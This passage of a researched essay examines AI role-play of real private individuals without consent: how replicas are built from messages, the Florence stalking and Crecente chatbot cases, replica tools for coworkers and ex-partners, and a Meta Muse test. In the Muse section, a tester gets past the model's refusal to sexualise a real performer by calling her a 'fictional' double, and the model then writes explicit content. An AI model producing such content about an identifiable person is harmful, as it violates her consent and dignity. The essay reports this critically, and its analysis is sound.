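# Should AI Models Role-Play Private Individuals Who Have Not Agreed?

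## What it means for a model to play a private person

AI role-play of private individuals is the use of an AI model to speak as a real person who is not famous, such as a former partner, a coworker or a classmate. The user supplies a name, a description or old messages, and the model answers in that person's voice. The person has not agreed and usually never finds out. This requires no special software. The large language models behind ordinary chatbots continue a text in the manner it suggests, so a sentence or two of instruction is enough to make one answer as somebody's manager.

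Four requests show the range of cases. In the *salary talk*, a user with a pay meeting coming up asks the model to play their boss, by name, so they can practise asking for more money. In the *rebuilt ex*, a user uploads years of messages exchanged with a former partner and asks to talk to that partner. In the *sexual scene*, a user asks for erotic role-play with a named adult coworker. In the *public bot*, a user makes a chatbot, gives it a neighbour's name and publishes it for other people to talk to.

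Sexual content about anyone under 18 is off limits everywhere and is not part of the debate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, lists it as the only kind of content that OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models prohibit outright.

### The person and the replica

A *private individual* is an identifiable real person who is not a public figure. The *absent party* is the person the model imitates, who takes no part in the conversation. This could be a boss, an ex, a coworker or a neighbour.

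*Identifiable* means that the user, or somebody else, can pick the person out from a name, a photo or a set of details. A name is often unnecessary, since "the night manager at the only hotel in town" is enough for anyone who lives there. Identifiability also depends on who is looking. A user can recognize someone they once lived with from a first name that would not identify that person to a stranger. Removing names from a record therefore gives limited protection. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* (Strasser, 2023) describes an art project in which the Berlin collective Laokoon took five years of one person's anonymized Google searches, reconstructed that person's life from them and re-enacted it in a film. When the artists confronted the person with the result, much of it proved strikingly accurate.

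A *replica* is a persona built to talk like one particular real person, and its *source material* is whatever the builder makes it from, such as chat logs, emails, photos or just the user's own account. The closest term in the research literature is "mimetic model", which *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines as an algorithm trained on one individual's data to simulate how that individual would behave in new situations. A deepfake typically shows a real person doing some fixed thing that never happened, whereas a replica can keep answering questions that nobody ever asked the real person. "Replica" is broader than "mimetic model" in that it also covers a persona based on three sentences of description.

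McIlroy-Young and colleagues also separate four roles: the target whom the model simulates, the creator who builds it, the operator who runs it and the interactor who talks to it. In the case of the rebuilt ex, the user fills every role except target. In the case of the public bot, the user is the creator and operator, and strangers are the interactors.

Much of the research on replicas concerns people who agreed to take part, often the researchers themselves. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitates one of the paper's own authors. It distinguishes "personalized" agents, which learn a user's preferences in order to serve that user, from "personal" agents, which reproduce the user's own voice and reasoning. The four requests fit neither category because the user wants a copy of somebody else. *Digital Doppelgangers* (Methuku and Myakala, 2025) offers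 a closer term, "unauthorized cloning", for making a replica of a person without their explicit permission. It separates clones of the living from "generative ghosts", or replicas of the dead, which have drawn more attention so far. The companion app Replika, for instance, grew out of a chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda made from saved conversations with a friend who had died. The people imitated in the four requests are alive, so somebody could ask for their consent, and they may see the user at work the next day.

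*Rehearsal* is role-play that prepares the user for a real conversation with the absent party, as in the salary talk. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call this using a mimetic model "as a means", and their examples include a job interview, a fund-raising pitch and a first date. They contrast it with use as an end in itself, where the user wants the conversation with the replica for its own sake and has no later meeting in mind. The rebuilt ex appears to be an example of the second kind, though some users might say they want to practise an apology.

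*Impersonation* here means presenting a replica to other people as if it were the person. In ordinary usage any imitation may count, but here role-play that the user knows to be role-play does not. Strasser, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, similarly calls a replica a "counterfeit" when it starts to speak on the person's behalf, or when someone passes off its output as that person's quoted or paraphrased views. Strasser helped train a model on Dennett's writings. The team asked his permission first, gave him the final say over who could use the model and which outputs they published, and labelled every output as machine-generated.

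### Who counts as private

Dennett was a well-known author and so clearly a public figure. A boss or a neighbour is usually clearly a private person. It is harder to classify people whom some strangers know, such as a local teacher or someone in a video that went viral last week.

American courts have struggled for decades to distinguish public people from private ones, because the distinction affects how hard it is to win a defamation suit. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials who sue over criticism of their official conduct have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this requirement to public figures. Private plaintiffs typically have to show only negligence.

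*Defamation of Teachers* (Cane, 1988) found that state courts disagreed about whether teachers who sue for defamation are public or private plaintiffs. Courts in Arizona and Illinois had held that teachers were public officials. Other decisions, in Illinois and Kansas, called them public figures, which also placed the heavier burden of proof on them. Courts in California, Florida, Maine and Virginia held that they were neither. Much of the disagreement came from a two-part test for public officials, which asks whether the job carries apparent governmental authority and whether the public has an independent interest in how the holder performs it. Courts that looked mainly at authority found that teachers had too little of it, while courts that looked mainly at public interest found plenty. Cane thought that teachers should count as public officials, and quoted a federal judge on how hard it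 is in general to sort public plaintiffs from private ones.

People who briefly go viral are even harder to classify. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that truly involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare", since most public figures have sought power or stepped into a controversy. That was a reasonable guess at the time. *Woman at center of viral 'kiss cam' moment at Coldplay concert* (Yu, 2025) reports on a woman whom a venue's camera filmed at a concert that July, and who first spoke about it publicly in December. *The Dark Side of "Going Viral"* (Oates, 2020) gives the example of a high school student who makes a silly TikTok clip with friends and wakes up to millions of views. The student chose to post the clip but not how many people would see it, and courts have disagreed about how much choice matters. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that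 a woman who had married into a prominent family did not become a public figure through her divorce, partly because she had not freely chosen to publicize her marriage. A year later, an Idaho court said that public figure status does not depend on whether a person wants it.

Oates also questions one reason for the distinction. Courts have reasoned that public figures can answer false statements through the media, but social media now gives almost everybody some access. That is a fair point about published falsehoods, but it has less force for private role-play, because the person being played cannot answer a conversation they do not know about.

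Platforms have tried using numerical thresholds instead. Under the rules that Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020) set out for review, anyone with 100,000 followers on one account was a public figure, and so was anyone whose name had appeared in the title, subtitle or preview of five news items within two years. The company's staff noted that there was "no documented rationale" for the 100,000 threshold and proposed raising it to a million. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy now uses the higher threshold, so a person with 300,000 followers, who used to count as public, is now private on that criterion. Meta also has a middle class of "limited scope public figures", which includes journalists, activists and people who became famous through involuntary means. It removes posts that sexualize adults in this class, as it does for private adults, but does not give them the protection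 that private adults have against claims about their romantic involvements. Someone made famous by a kiss cam would therefore lack that protection. Private adults must see the post and report it themselves to get it.

These tests settle who must prove what in court, or which posts a platform takes down, and nobody wrote them with role-play in mind. But one of their ideas also applies to role-play. *Gertz* recognized that a person may be a public figure for only a limited range of issues, so whether someone counts as public depends on the subject as well as the person. A teacher's conduct in the classroom may be a matter of local debate while the same teacher's marriage is private, and a request to play that teacher could concern either.

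### Three ways to make a model sound like someone

Wellyanto and colleagues list three methods of building a clone. The builder can describe the person in a prompt (prompt engineering), have the model look things up in the person's messages (retrieval-augmented generation), or train the model further on those messages (fine-tuning).

The simplest method is a written description. The user tells the model that the boss is blunt, likes figures and will say the budget is frozen, and the model fills in the rest from its general knowledge of how bosses talk. This is enough for the salary talk. A builder who has some real messages can paste a few beneath the description as samples. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) gave its models a hand-picked snippet of chat, between 15 and 38 messages long. A model can also write the description. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences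 Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write one from a social media user's past replies, then added ten of those replies. These methods change only the text the model receives, not the model itself, so a new conversation without that text has no trace of the persona.

Retrieval suits a larger archive, such as the rebuilt ex's years of messages. Software converts each stored message, or a summary of a group of messages, into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the user types something new, the software converts that too, finds the closest stored passages and adds them to the model's instructions before it answers. If the user mentions Lisbon, the model receives what the ex wrote about Lisbon. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, supplied five passages at a time. A plain search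 tends to return scraps without their context, so Shi and colleagues built a memory in three layers. A language model first turned conversations into individual memories, then merged related memories, then drew general themes from those. During a chat, another program chose a relevant theme, such as "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)", and followed it to details such as particular tournaments.

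Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. The builder cuts old chats into examples, each pairing a conversation up to some point with the reply the person sent next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that reply more likely. Builders often leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, a technique called LoRA, which Shi and colleagues found less prone to random changes of topic. Their smallest training set had 500 examples, and they put the computing cost at under $5.

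Fine-tuning and retrieval capture different aspects of a person. Guo and colleagues built systems from about 72,000 of a volunteer's private messages, spanning ten years, and asked each system what films or shows it liked. The fine-tuned model gave a short, casual reply about mysteries and sci-fi and asked the same question back. The retrieval system named *The Lord of the Rings* in generic phrasing. A system that combined the two answered briefly and named *Interstellar*. Guo and colleagues conclude that training mostly supplies the style and retrieval the substance. However, the three answers do not agree on what the volunteer likes to watch, and how close any method comes to the real person has to be tested by experiment.

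The methods differ in what the builder must hand over about the absent person. A description contains the user's impressions and perhaps some facts. Retrieval stores the person's actual words and can reproduce them. Fine-tuning spreads the influence of those words across the model's weights, which makes a single message hard to find and delete. A chat log also has at least two authors. Shi and colleagues trained only on exchanges with conversation partners who had consented. Commercial assistants now connect to users' message archives, and Wellyanto and colleagues report that the strongest public objection to one such release was that the people on the other side of those conversations had never agreed to the connection.

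### Where the four requests differ

None of the four absent parties has agreed, so consent does not tell the requests apart. Five other features do.

| Request | Purpose | Source material | Audience | Sexual content | Is anyone deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary talk | Rehearsal | The user's description | The user | No | No |
| Rebuilt ex | Talking to the replica for its own sake | Years of private messages | The user | Not as asked | No, the user knows it is a replica |
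| Sexual scene | Erotic role-play | A name and the user's description | The user | Yes | No |
| Public bot | Publication, as a joke, a tribute or an attack | Whatever the user puts in | Anyone who finds it | Not necessarily | Visitors may be |

These features vary independently. The sexual scene involves no deception, but a public bot can deceive every visitor even if it discusses only everyday matters such as hedges and bin collections. Clearly labeling the bot would remove most of the deception without reducing its audience.

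The entries can also change during or after a conversation. The role-play with the simulated ex may turn sexual on the tenth evening. After the salary talk, a user can send colleagues a screenshot of the simulated boss's words and present them as the real boss's, which makes it impersonation even though the text of the role-play is the same. Purpose is the least visible of the five because the model has only the user's word for it. A user who wants to rehearse a difficult talk with an ex and a user who wants the ex's simulated company for an evening can start with the same sentence and the same upload.

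## Documented cases of people harmed by chatbots made in their likeness

Most of the public evidence that a chatbot replica can harm the person it imitates comes from a federal stalking prosecution in Massachusetts, and much of the rest comes from the case of a chatbot named after a murdered teenager. In both cases, strangers could talk to the replica.

### The Florence case

James Florence Jr., an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, spent about 16 years harassing women he knew. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which his lawyer also signed, records his admissions and covers seven victims, including a friend of almost 20 years and a girl he had known since she was seven.

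Florence made chatbots of only one of the seven, a university professor. He had met her through a mutual friend and had gone to parties at her house, according to the local news site Plymouth Independent. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he used her name, image and personal details to create at least three chatbots on two platforms. If a user asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real home address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

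Florence admitted all of this in the agreed statement, which is therefore the best source on the chatbots, though it does not name the platforms. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* identified one as CrushOn.ai, which advertised unfiltered sexual chat but banned images of real people, including people the user knew. The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) also named JanitorAI, where Florence's public description of the bot invited users to seduce the professor.

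According to a 2024 FBI affidavit quoted by 404 Media, Florence had entered the professor's date of birth, job, education, hobbies and usual way of dressing, as well as the names and jobs of her husband and a close friend, and the date of her mother's death. The FBI agent relied on subscriber records for one of the bots and a conversation with a chatbot administrator to describe how the bot would answer a question about the professor's address. This is good evidence of how Florence had set up the bot, but it does not show how many strangers got the address from it.

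The Guardian also reported that Florence told the chatbots to answer "yes" if a user asked whether the professor was sexually adventurous, but this detail is less certain. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) describes a false persona with invented sexual preferences, but it links that persona to a different victim and lists it separately from the chatbots. Both accounts could be true, but of the claims about the chatbots, Florence specifically admitted only that they used the professor's personal information, including her address.

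The chatbots were a small part of what Florence did. He ran 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, many in his victims' names. He also broke into victims' real accounts, stole their underwear and posted thousands of fake sexual images. This other abuse makes it hard to tell how much harm the chatbots added. By February 2023, months before he made the first chatbot, he had posted the professor's address, phone number and driver's license on another website, and strangers had threatened to send images of her to coworkers or students unless she produced sexual ones.

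Florence pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one count of possessing child pornography, which agents found on his hard drive. In July, Judge Richard Stearns sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defense for 57 months, Plymouth Independent reported. None of the eight counts was specifically for making a chatbot. The child pornography count alone carried up to 20 years, and each cyberstalking count up to five, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women* (2025). The sentence therefore does not show how seriously the court took the chatbots.

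### The Crecente case

Jennifer Ann Crecente was a high school senior in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Her father, Drew Crecente, started a nonprofit in her name to raise awareness of teenage dating violence, and set up a Google Alert for any mention of her or the organization. On October 2, 2024, the alert led him to a Character.AI chatbot with her name and yearbook photo. Character.AI offered more than 100 million characters, many of them made by users, according to Futurism's *An AI Company Published a Chatbot Based on a Murdered Woman*.

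The bot's profile presented her as a friendly expert on journalism, video games and pop culture. Her father said none of this was true of her. Futurism suggested an AI model had probably confused her with her uncle, Brian Crecente, who founded the video game site Kotaku. If so, whoever made the bot may have supplied little more than a name and a photo. A counter on the page showed 69 chats.

Drew Crecente asked Character.AI through its support form to delete the bot, keep its records of who had made it and prevent anyone from making another. He got an automated reply with a case number. His brother complained on X, where he had almost 31,000 followers, and the company replied there an hour and a half later that it was removing the bot for breaking its impersonation rules. According to Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024), the father still had no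 personal reply. He told the outlet he was angry on behalf of people who didn't have a platform or a brother with a background in journalism.

The harm in Jennifer Crecente's case fell on her family, because she was dead. She could not be asked for consent, read the false profile or lose work because of it, so the case cannot show how such a bot affects the person it imitates. A living person could suffer directly, since strangers might look for her and acquaintances might believe the profile. She could also object in her own name, but the speed of the response to a public complaint in this case suggests that her objection might achieve little without public attention.

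### Other bots of real people

Character.AI told Business Insider that it used blocklists to prevent impersonation. Five months later, Megan Garcia, who was suing the company over the suicide of her son Sewell Setzer III, found a bot based on him on the service. Her lawyers found several more with a simple search, Fortune (2025) reported. The bots' biographies and automatic messages included jokes about an "AI girlfriend" and the words "help me". By the time of the article, three of the bots had disappeared, and a fourth was still listed but returned an error when a chat was opened.

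The British regulator Ofcom wrote in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) that users of one platform had made "virtual clones" of real people and of dead children, including the teenagers Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

Most of these reports concern dead children, but EMARKETER's *Character AI's personas spark a new tech-ethics clash*, which draws on WIRED's 2024 reporting, notes that people had also used Character.AI to make personas of living people without their consent. This is evidence that the practice had reached a mainstream service, but it is much weaker evidence of harm than the Florence case, because a bot made without consent may have no users.

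Reports from 2025 and 2026 about classmates, teachers, coworkers and former partners mostly describe uses of AI other than chatbots made in their likeness. In schools, the prominent problem is fake images. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reports that many educators know little about the risk. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in April 2026, in which a woman alleges that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to write clinical-style reports that portrayed her as dangerous and psychologically defective, then sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. The account involves no replica, and a model that refused to role-play anybody could still have written the reports.

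TechRadar's recent article *I thought AI girlfriends were unsettling*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, describes people who feed chat logs, photos and social media posts into AI tools after a breakup so they can talk to a copy of their former partner. The article raises concerns about consent and privacy that may well be justified, but it does not document harm to any of the people copied.

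### The harms these cases show

Physical danger is the most serious of the harms and the hardest to trace to a chatbot. The Guardian reported that the chatbot's invitation led strangers to pull into the professor's driveway and park outside her house. The agreed statement does not mention these visitors, and her address was already on other websites. The chatbot still plausibly made matters worse, because it could add an apparent invitation to that address in the middle of a sexual conversation. The professor and her husband installed cameras and hung sleigh bells on their door handles, and she began carrying pepper spray and knives. They were responding to the whole campaign, so these precautions show how frightened she was but not how much of that fear the chatbots caused.

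The disclosure of personal data is easier to establish, because Florence admitted that he had given the chatbots the professor's details and that they could pass on her address. This harm does not require a good imitation or users who mistake the chatbot for a human. Users of a site for designing chatbots presumably knew that they were talking to one, and a label saying "this is an AI" would not have made the address less accurate.

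Both main cases involved false statements. The profile that described Jennifer Crecente as a video game expert was absurd and hurtful but put nobody in danger, while the invitation in the professor's name was dangerous because a stranger could act on it. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that the Crecente bot was "not quite impersonation", since it was apparently clear to users that it was an AI model. That seems right about the bot's nature, but users who know a bot is artificial can still believe what it tells them about the person.

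The Crecente family described distress more fully than any other harm. Drew Crecente spoke of his sorrow at having to face his daughter's death again. Sue Morris, who directs bereavement services at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, said that unexpectedly seeing a dead relative's likeness can be very painful even many years later. Living people may instead fear meeting strangers who have talked to an imitation of them. One of Florence's other victims, whom he imitated through fake accounts rather than chatbots, became nervous about going to the grocery store in case someone there thought they had talked to her online. A public replica could cause the same fear, and it can hold far more conversations than one man using fake accounts.

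To get a replica removed, people who never used the service have to discover it, work out how to complain and keep checking for new copies. Garcia's lawyers did some of this for her. Brian Crecente asked why it was "up to the grieving and the aggrieved" to report such bots and hope that a company would act. A complaint can also fail. Twitter refused to take down an account that Florence had made in one victim's name, and the account was still public in February 2025, five months after his arrest. That was an ordinary fake account, but a person who finds a chatbot of herself also depends on a company's decision.

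### Why case reports cannot give a rate

People know about these chatbots largely because all of them were public. Google indexed the Crecente bot, and Garcia's lawyers could search for the Setzer bots. A private conversation leaves nothing for the person being imitated to find, so evidence of private use tends to come from an investigation or an accident. Agents with a search warrant examined Florence's devices and found screenshots in which his Snapchat assistant, "My AI", looked strikingly like the professor in one of her own photos.

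The FBI obtained a man's prompts to the chatbot Grok while investigating him for cyberstalking, Court Watch reported. In November 2025, Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot and image service, left nearly two million images and videos open to the public. According to Mashable's *'Spicy' AI chatbot and image generator left millions of photos exposed* (2025), the exposed data included photos of women who were not famous, along with names and workplaces. Both cases concern images rather than conversations, but they show that people involve private individuals in sexual uses of AI without their knowledge. Sexual role-play of private individuals is therefore probably more common than its near absence from case reports suggests.

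The reports also overrepresent shocking stories and people who can attract attention. A murdered teenager whose uncle founded a well-known website is more likely to make the news than an office worker whose colleague made a mildly insulting bot. Uses that go well, such as rehearsing a salary talk with a simulated boss, don't lead to incident reports. The lack of documented victims from rehearsal could mean that it rarely hurts anyone, or that the people being simulated never hear about it. I see some reason to favor the first explanation, because the gravest harms in the Florence case occurred only because strangers received information about the professor, and a rehearsal need not give strangers any information.

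The known cases cannot show how often these chatbots cause harm. Nobody has established how many of Character.AI's 100 million characters imitate private individuals, and that figure excludes conversations on general-purpose chatbots. The count of harmful cases is also unreliable, because accounts of the same case differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 916* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures and misuse, dates Florence's AI tactics to around 2017 and refers to chatbots of "victims" in the plural, while the agreed statement dates the chatbots to 2023 and 2024 and describes them for only one victim.

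Few academic studies address this kind of harm. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six of the 12 were about one companion app, Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier, when Florence had only just begun to build his chatbots.

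## What people build and what current products allow

Private replicas rarely become public, but some of the tools for making them are public, and their documentation describes the inputs and outputs. The best documented is COLLEAGUE.SKILL, an open-source program that spread through China in spring 2026. It turns a coworker's messages and documents into files that let an AI model work and talk somewhat like that coworker. Jiang, in *Colleague Skill*, reports that the program went viral as a meme among young Chinese workers who were already uneasy about AI and their jobs. Its developer, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a whim that took under four hours to build.

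In the project's description, Zhou gave the practical reason that when a colleague quits and leaves "a mountain of unmaintained docs", the people who remain have to make sense of them. Zhou also promised "cyber-immortality" there.

### A colleague as a folder of text

To copy a colleague with the program described in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the user enters an alias and provides source material. The program accepts email archives, PDFs, screenshots, exported WeChat databases and messages from workplace apps such as Slack, Feishu and DingTalk. The user can also just type a description.

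A language model then extracts what the paper calls two tracks from the material. The capability track records how the person works. For an engineer, this might be a checklist for reviewing other people's code, with login security ahead of minor matters, or rules of thumb for deciding when an outage needs a manager. The behaviour track records how the person talks and deals with others.

The result is a *skill*, a folder of mostly text files in a format that the AI company Anthropic introduced for instructions its model Claude can load when needed. One file holds the capability track, another holds the behaviour track and a third combines them, so the user can run the whole imitation or either half alone. This is the written-description method from the first section, except that software writes the description from the person's own messages. The folder works in several programs, including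 Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so a user can use the same imitation with different companies' models.

Keeping the tracks apart could also benefit the person being imitated. Someone who needs a departed engineer's review checklist could run the capability track alone and get the checklist without the engineer's jokes. Zhou and colleagues suggest this for cases where copying a person's style is inappropriate. They have not tested whether the checklist stays as useful without the style, or whether any of these skills reproduces a person faithfully.

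Users can correct a skill in ordinary language. If someone types "he would not say that", the program stores the situation, the wrong reply and the right one, then saves a new version and keeps the old one so the user can restore it. The colleague being imitated takes no part in this, so a user who remembers a former manager as cruel can correct the imitation until it is cruel, and the program will save each change as a correction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can encode the editor's bias and make disputed material look more settled than it is.

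The program has three presets. The colleague preset uses work documents and chats. The celebrity preset uses interviews, speeches and published writing, and checks whether the result cites its sources and marks where evidence is thin. The relationship preset uses private conversations with someone close to the user. All three use the same underlying system and differ mainly in their prompts, sources and assumptions about consent.

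The paper names "non-consensual simulation" and the misuse of private chats as risks of the relationship preset, which it presents "not as an endorsement of unconstrained use". It also says that responsible deployment requires "explicit participation", but it describes no step at which the program contacts the person being simulated or asks the user whether that person agreed. The safeguards it describes are local storage, editing, deletion and a choice about whether to publish, all of which the user controls. Anyone who submits a skill to the project's public gallery is supposed to attest to having the right to share it, which also relies on the user's word. For the workplace, the paper refers to "organizational consent". An employer may well have authority over a company's documents, but its permission does not mean that the colleague has agreed.

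That gap matters because employers are potential users too. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, cite reporting by the Chinese outlet Caixin that firms have used former employees' chat histories, documents and decision-making habits to train "digital workers" that continue their tasks. They point out that other people may take a digital worker's output as the former employee's own judgment, while the employee can neither refuse nor correct it. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how many firms do this, but it does show that the person who wants the replica may have much more power than the person it imitates, unlike in the salary talk, where the person imitated is the boss.

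On May 28, 2026, COLLEAGUE.SKILL had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark or applaud them. Its gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. Zhou and colleagues warn that these counts show how widely the project has been distributed, not how well it works or how people have adopted it. A meme can collect stars from people who never install it. The gallery count includes skills based on public figures and misses any skill that a user made of a coworker and kept on a laptop.

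### Former partners

Programmers soon adapted the idea to romantic relationships. *Ex-Partner.skill*, which is very close to the rebuilt ex, credits COLLEAGUE.SKILL for its design and invites users to "distill your ex into an AI Skill".

The user types a command, picks a codename for the ex and can skip every other question. The project's documentation recommends exported WeChat conversations as the richest source. The program also accepts messages from QQ, an older Chinese chat service, as well as screenshots of social media posts and the user's own memories. It can also extract dates and locations from photos, because many cameras and phones store them in the image file.

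It then builds a "relationship memory" and a persona. The memory covers places the couple went, inside jokes, sweet moments and patterns in their fights. The persona covers how the ex spoke, showed emotion and behaved in a relationship. Optional tags such as "jealous", "silent treatment" and "leaves on read" mean the replica can also imitate unpleasant behavior. In one example from the documentation, the user tells the replica late at night that they miss their ex, and it tells them to get some sleep.

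The project's stated purpose is "personal reflection and emotional healing only", and its rules ban harassment, stalking and invasion of privacy. The documentation gives no way to enforce the ban, which would be hard to do in a program that runs on the user's own computer. The ban is also hard to reconcile with the recommended source material, which is years of private messages. In them the ex discussed their health, family and friends on the understanding that only one person would read it. The central question is whether loading these messages into a replica already invades the ex's privacy, and the rules don't address it.

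Ending the imitation is easy for the user, who can delete the replica with a command called "let-go". The ex has no such command.

There is little reporting on what users get from a replica of an ex. Digital Today, a Korean outlet that summarized coverage from TechRadar and the *South China Morning Post* in May 2026, calls users' experiences mixed but describes only one. That user uploaded thousands of messages, went through a second breakup with the replica, and said this helped them see the relationship more rationally and move on. The case against replicas comes from a psychotherapist's warning about prolonged grief, not from an unhappy user. One satisfied user shows that a replica can serve a purpose its user values, but not how often that happens, and people who still talk to a replica every night may be less likely to tell a reporter about it.

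### Access to the other half of a conversation

Exporting years of messages used to take some effort. On August 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages on a Mac, summarize conversations, draft replies and send them. Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the user must install the plugin and grant several permissions, including full disk access. The other people in the conversations do not have to give permission.

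OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default, does not automatically upload or index a user's message history, and lets ChatGPT read messages only when a request calls for them. These limits address the concern that ChatGPT reads everyone's messages in the background, but they do not protect someone whose former partner asks ChatGPT to read the messages the two exchanged.

The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that people who exchange messages with a user of the plugin "will never know that I have a third party inside that application", and he compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson, the chief technology officer of the security company Lookout, thought the comparison was "a little too strong", because spyware takes information without the user's permission and this feature is off until the user turns it on. Richardson is right about the user, but Walsh's complaint concerns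 the user's correspondents, who gave no permission in either case. Richardson agreed that the plugin introduces "significant risk" to a channel people have regarded as secure.

People could already take a screenshot of a private message or paste it into a chatbot, but Walsh argues that a screenshot betrays one confidence, whereas the plugin lets a third party into the conversation. For replicas, the difference in scale seems more important, since a searchable archive covers far more of a person's life than a few pasted messages. Wellyanto and colleagues counted 2,949 other people in the message archive of the one author their system imitated.

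The plugin supplies source material, but it isn't a tool for building replicas, and the coverage describes nobody using it for that. Whether ChatGPT would then answer as the ex depends on the model's rules and how well it follows them.

It is also hard for the other party to protect themselves. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* notes that people do not always know whether someone they are talking to has given a company's chatbot access to the conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues think such access breaches the norms under which people sent the messages, and they want messaging services to handle consent. A service such as Apple's could notify the other person and let them refuse for a particular conversation or withdraw permission later. The August plugin bypasses such controls by reading the copy of the messages on the user's own computer. Even a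 good consent system would work poorly for old archives, because many of the people in them have changed numbers, lost touch or died.

### Muse and the fictional double

A model can also refuse to play a part, whatever material the user supplies. In one public test from November 2026, a model refused, but the tester got past the refusal with little effort.

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on September 8, 2026. It quickly reached the top of the US download chart for iPhone apps, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026). *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026) describes a conversation in which Vanniall, an adult performer, tested Muse. Her fans had told her that they "practiced" talking to her with chatbots, so she posed as such a fan to find out what they were practising.

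Vanniall first asked Muse what she was like personally and requested four photos that showed her personality. Muse replied that it had no private details, then summarized her public life, including her complaint that Meta let Muse talk about sex while restricting the accounts of performers like her, and her trouble getting deepfakes of herself taken down. So the conversation already contained evidence that Vanniall was a real woman who objected to AI imitations of her.

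She then wrote that she was looking forward to meeting Vanniall at a convention and wanted to do well. She asked Muse to play Vanniall, stay in character and supply a new image with each reply, and Muse agreed. Up to this point, the request was a rehearsal much like the salary talk.

Next, Vanniall told Muse that the character shouldn't say no to anything. Muse refused, saying it would not portray a real person that way, especially in anything sexual, and offered to continue with a friendly meeting. She replied that this was an intimate meeting at an adult convention, so Muse could research what Vanniall does in her work and have the character consent accordingly. Muse refused again, saying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay."

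That is a good answer, but Muse was still willing to create a "fictional" version of Vanniall, which Cole describes as identical to the real one. The role-play became sexually explicit, and the double accepted and escalated every advance, in a setting where a real fan had recently grabbed Vanniall and tried to pull her toward the bathrooms. In Cole's *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)* (2026), Vanniall objects that the double never suggested stopping or moving somewhere private, even though the supposed fan had asked to learn how to talk to women.

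The reason for Muse's two refusals was sound, and it applied equally to the double. If Vanniall's work does not amount to consent to a sexual scene with a fan, calling her fictional does not change that. The safeguard seems to have depended on whether the conversation called her real, not on whether she was still recognizable.

Cole also reports that Muse later acknowledged crossing a line. This is weak evidence about why the safeguard failed, because chatbots readily agree with users who accuse them of something. The refusals are more informative because they came before the explicit scene and show that the model could produce the relevant objection without help.

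In *'Way more terrifying than I expected'* (Cole, 2026), the reporter says she tried the same thing with Muse and also found the results disturbing. This makes it less likely that the first conversation was a fluke. Still, a handful of conversations cannot show how often Muse behaves this way, and Meta can change the model at any time.

The result applies to private individuals only by inference. Vanniall calls herself a public figure, makes sexual material for a living, and was testing her own likeness, so the test did not involve imitating an unwilling person. Her profession may have made Muse more willing to write a sexual scene. A model that knows nothing about the coworker might be more cautious.

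There is a reason to expect the opposite, though. Muse could look Vanniall up and confirm that she was real, but it could not do that for most coworkers. A user who was refused could change the coworker's name and keep her job, appearance and way of talking. The model could then infer that the new character was the same woman only from the earlier part of the conversation. If the user had changed the name from the start, the model would not have that evidence.

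The test is also relevant to rehearsal. Vanniall's opening request was harmless, and a model that refused it would also have to refuse many people who are nervous about meeting someone. The problem began when the user started to dictate how the other person would respond. A simulated boss who must agree to every raise would also be poor practice for the salary talk, though that exchange would be much less ugly.

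### How common imitation of private individuals is

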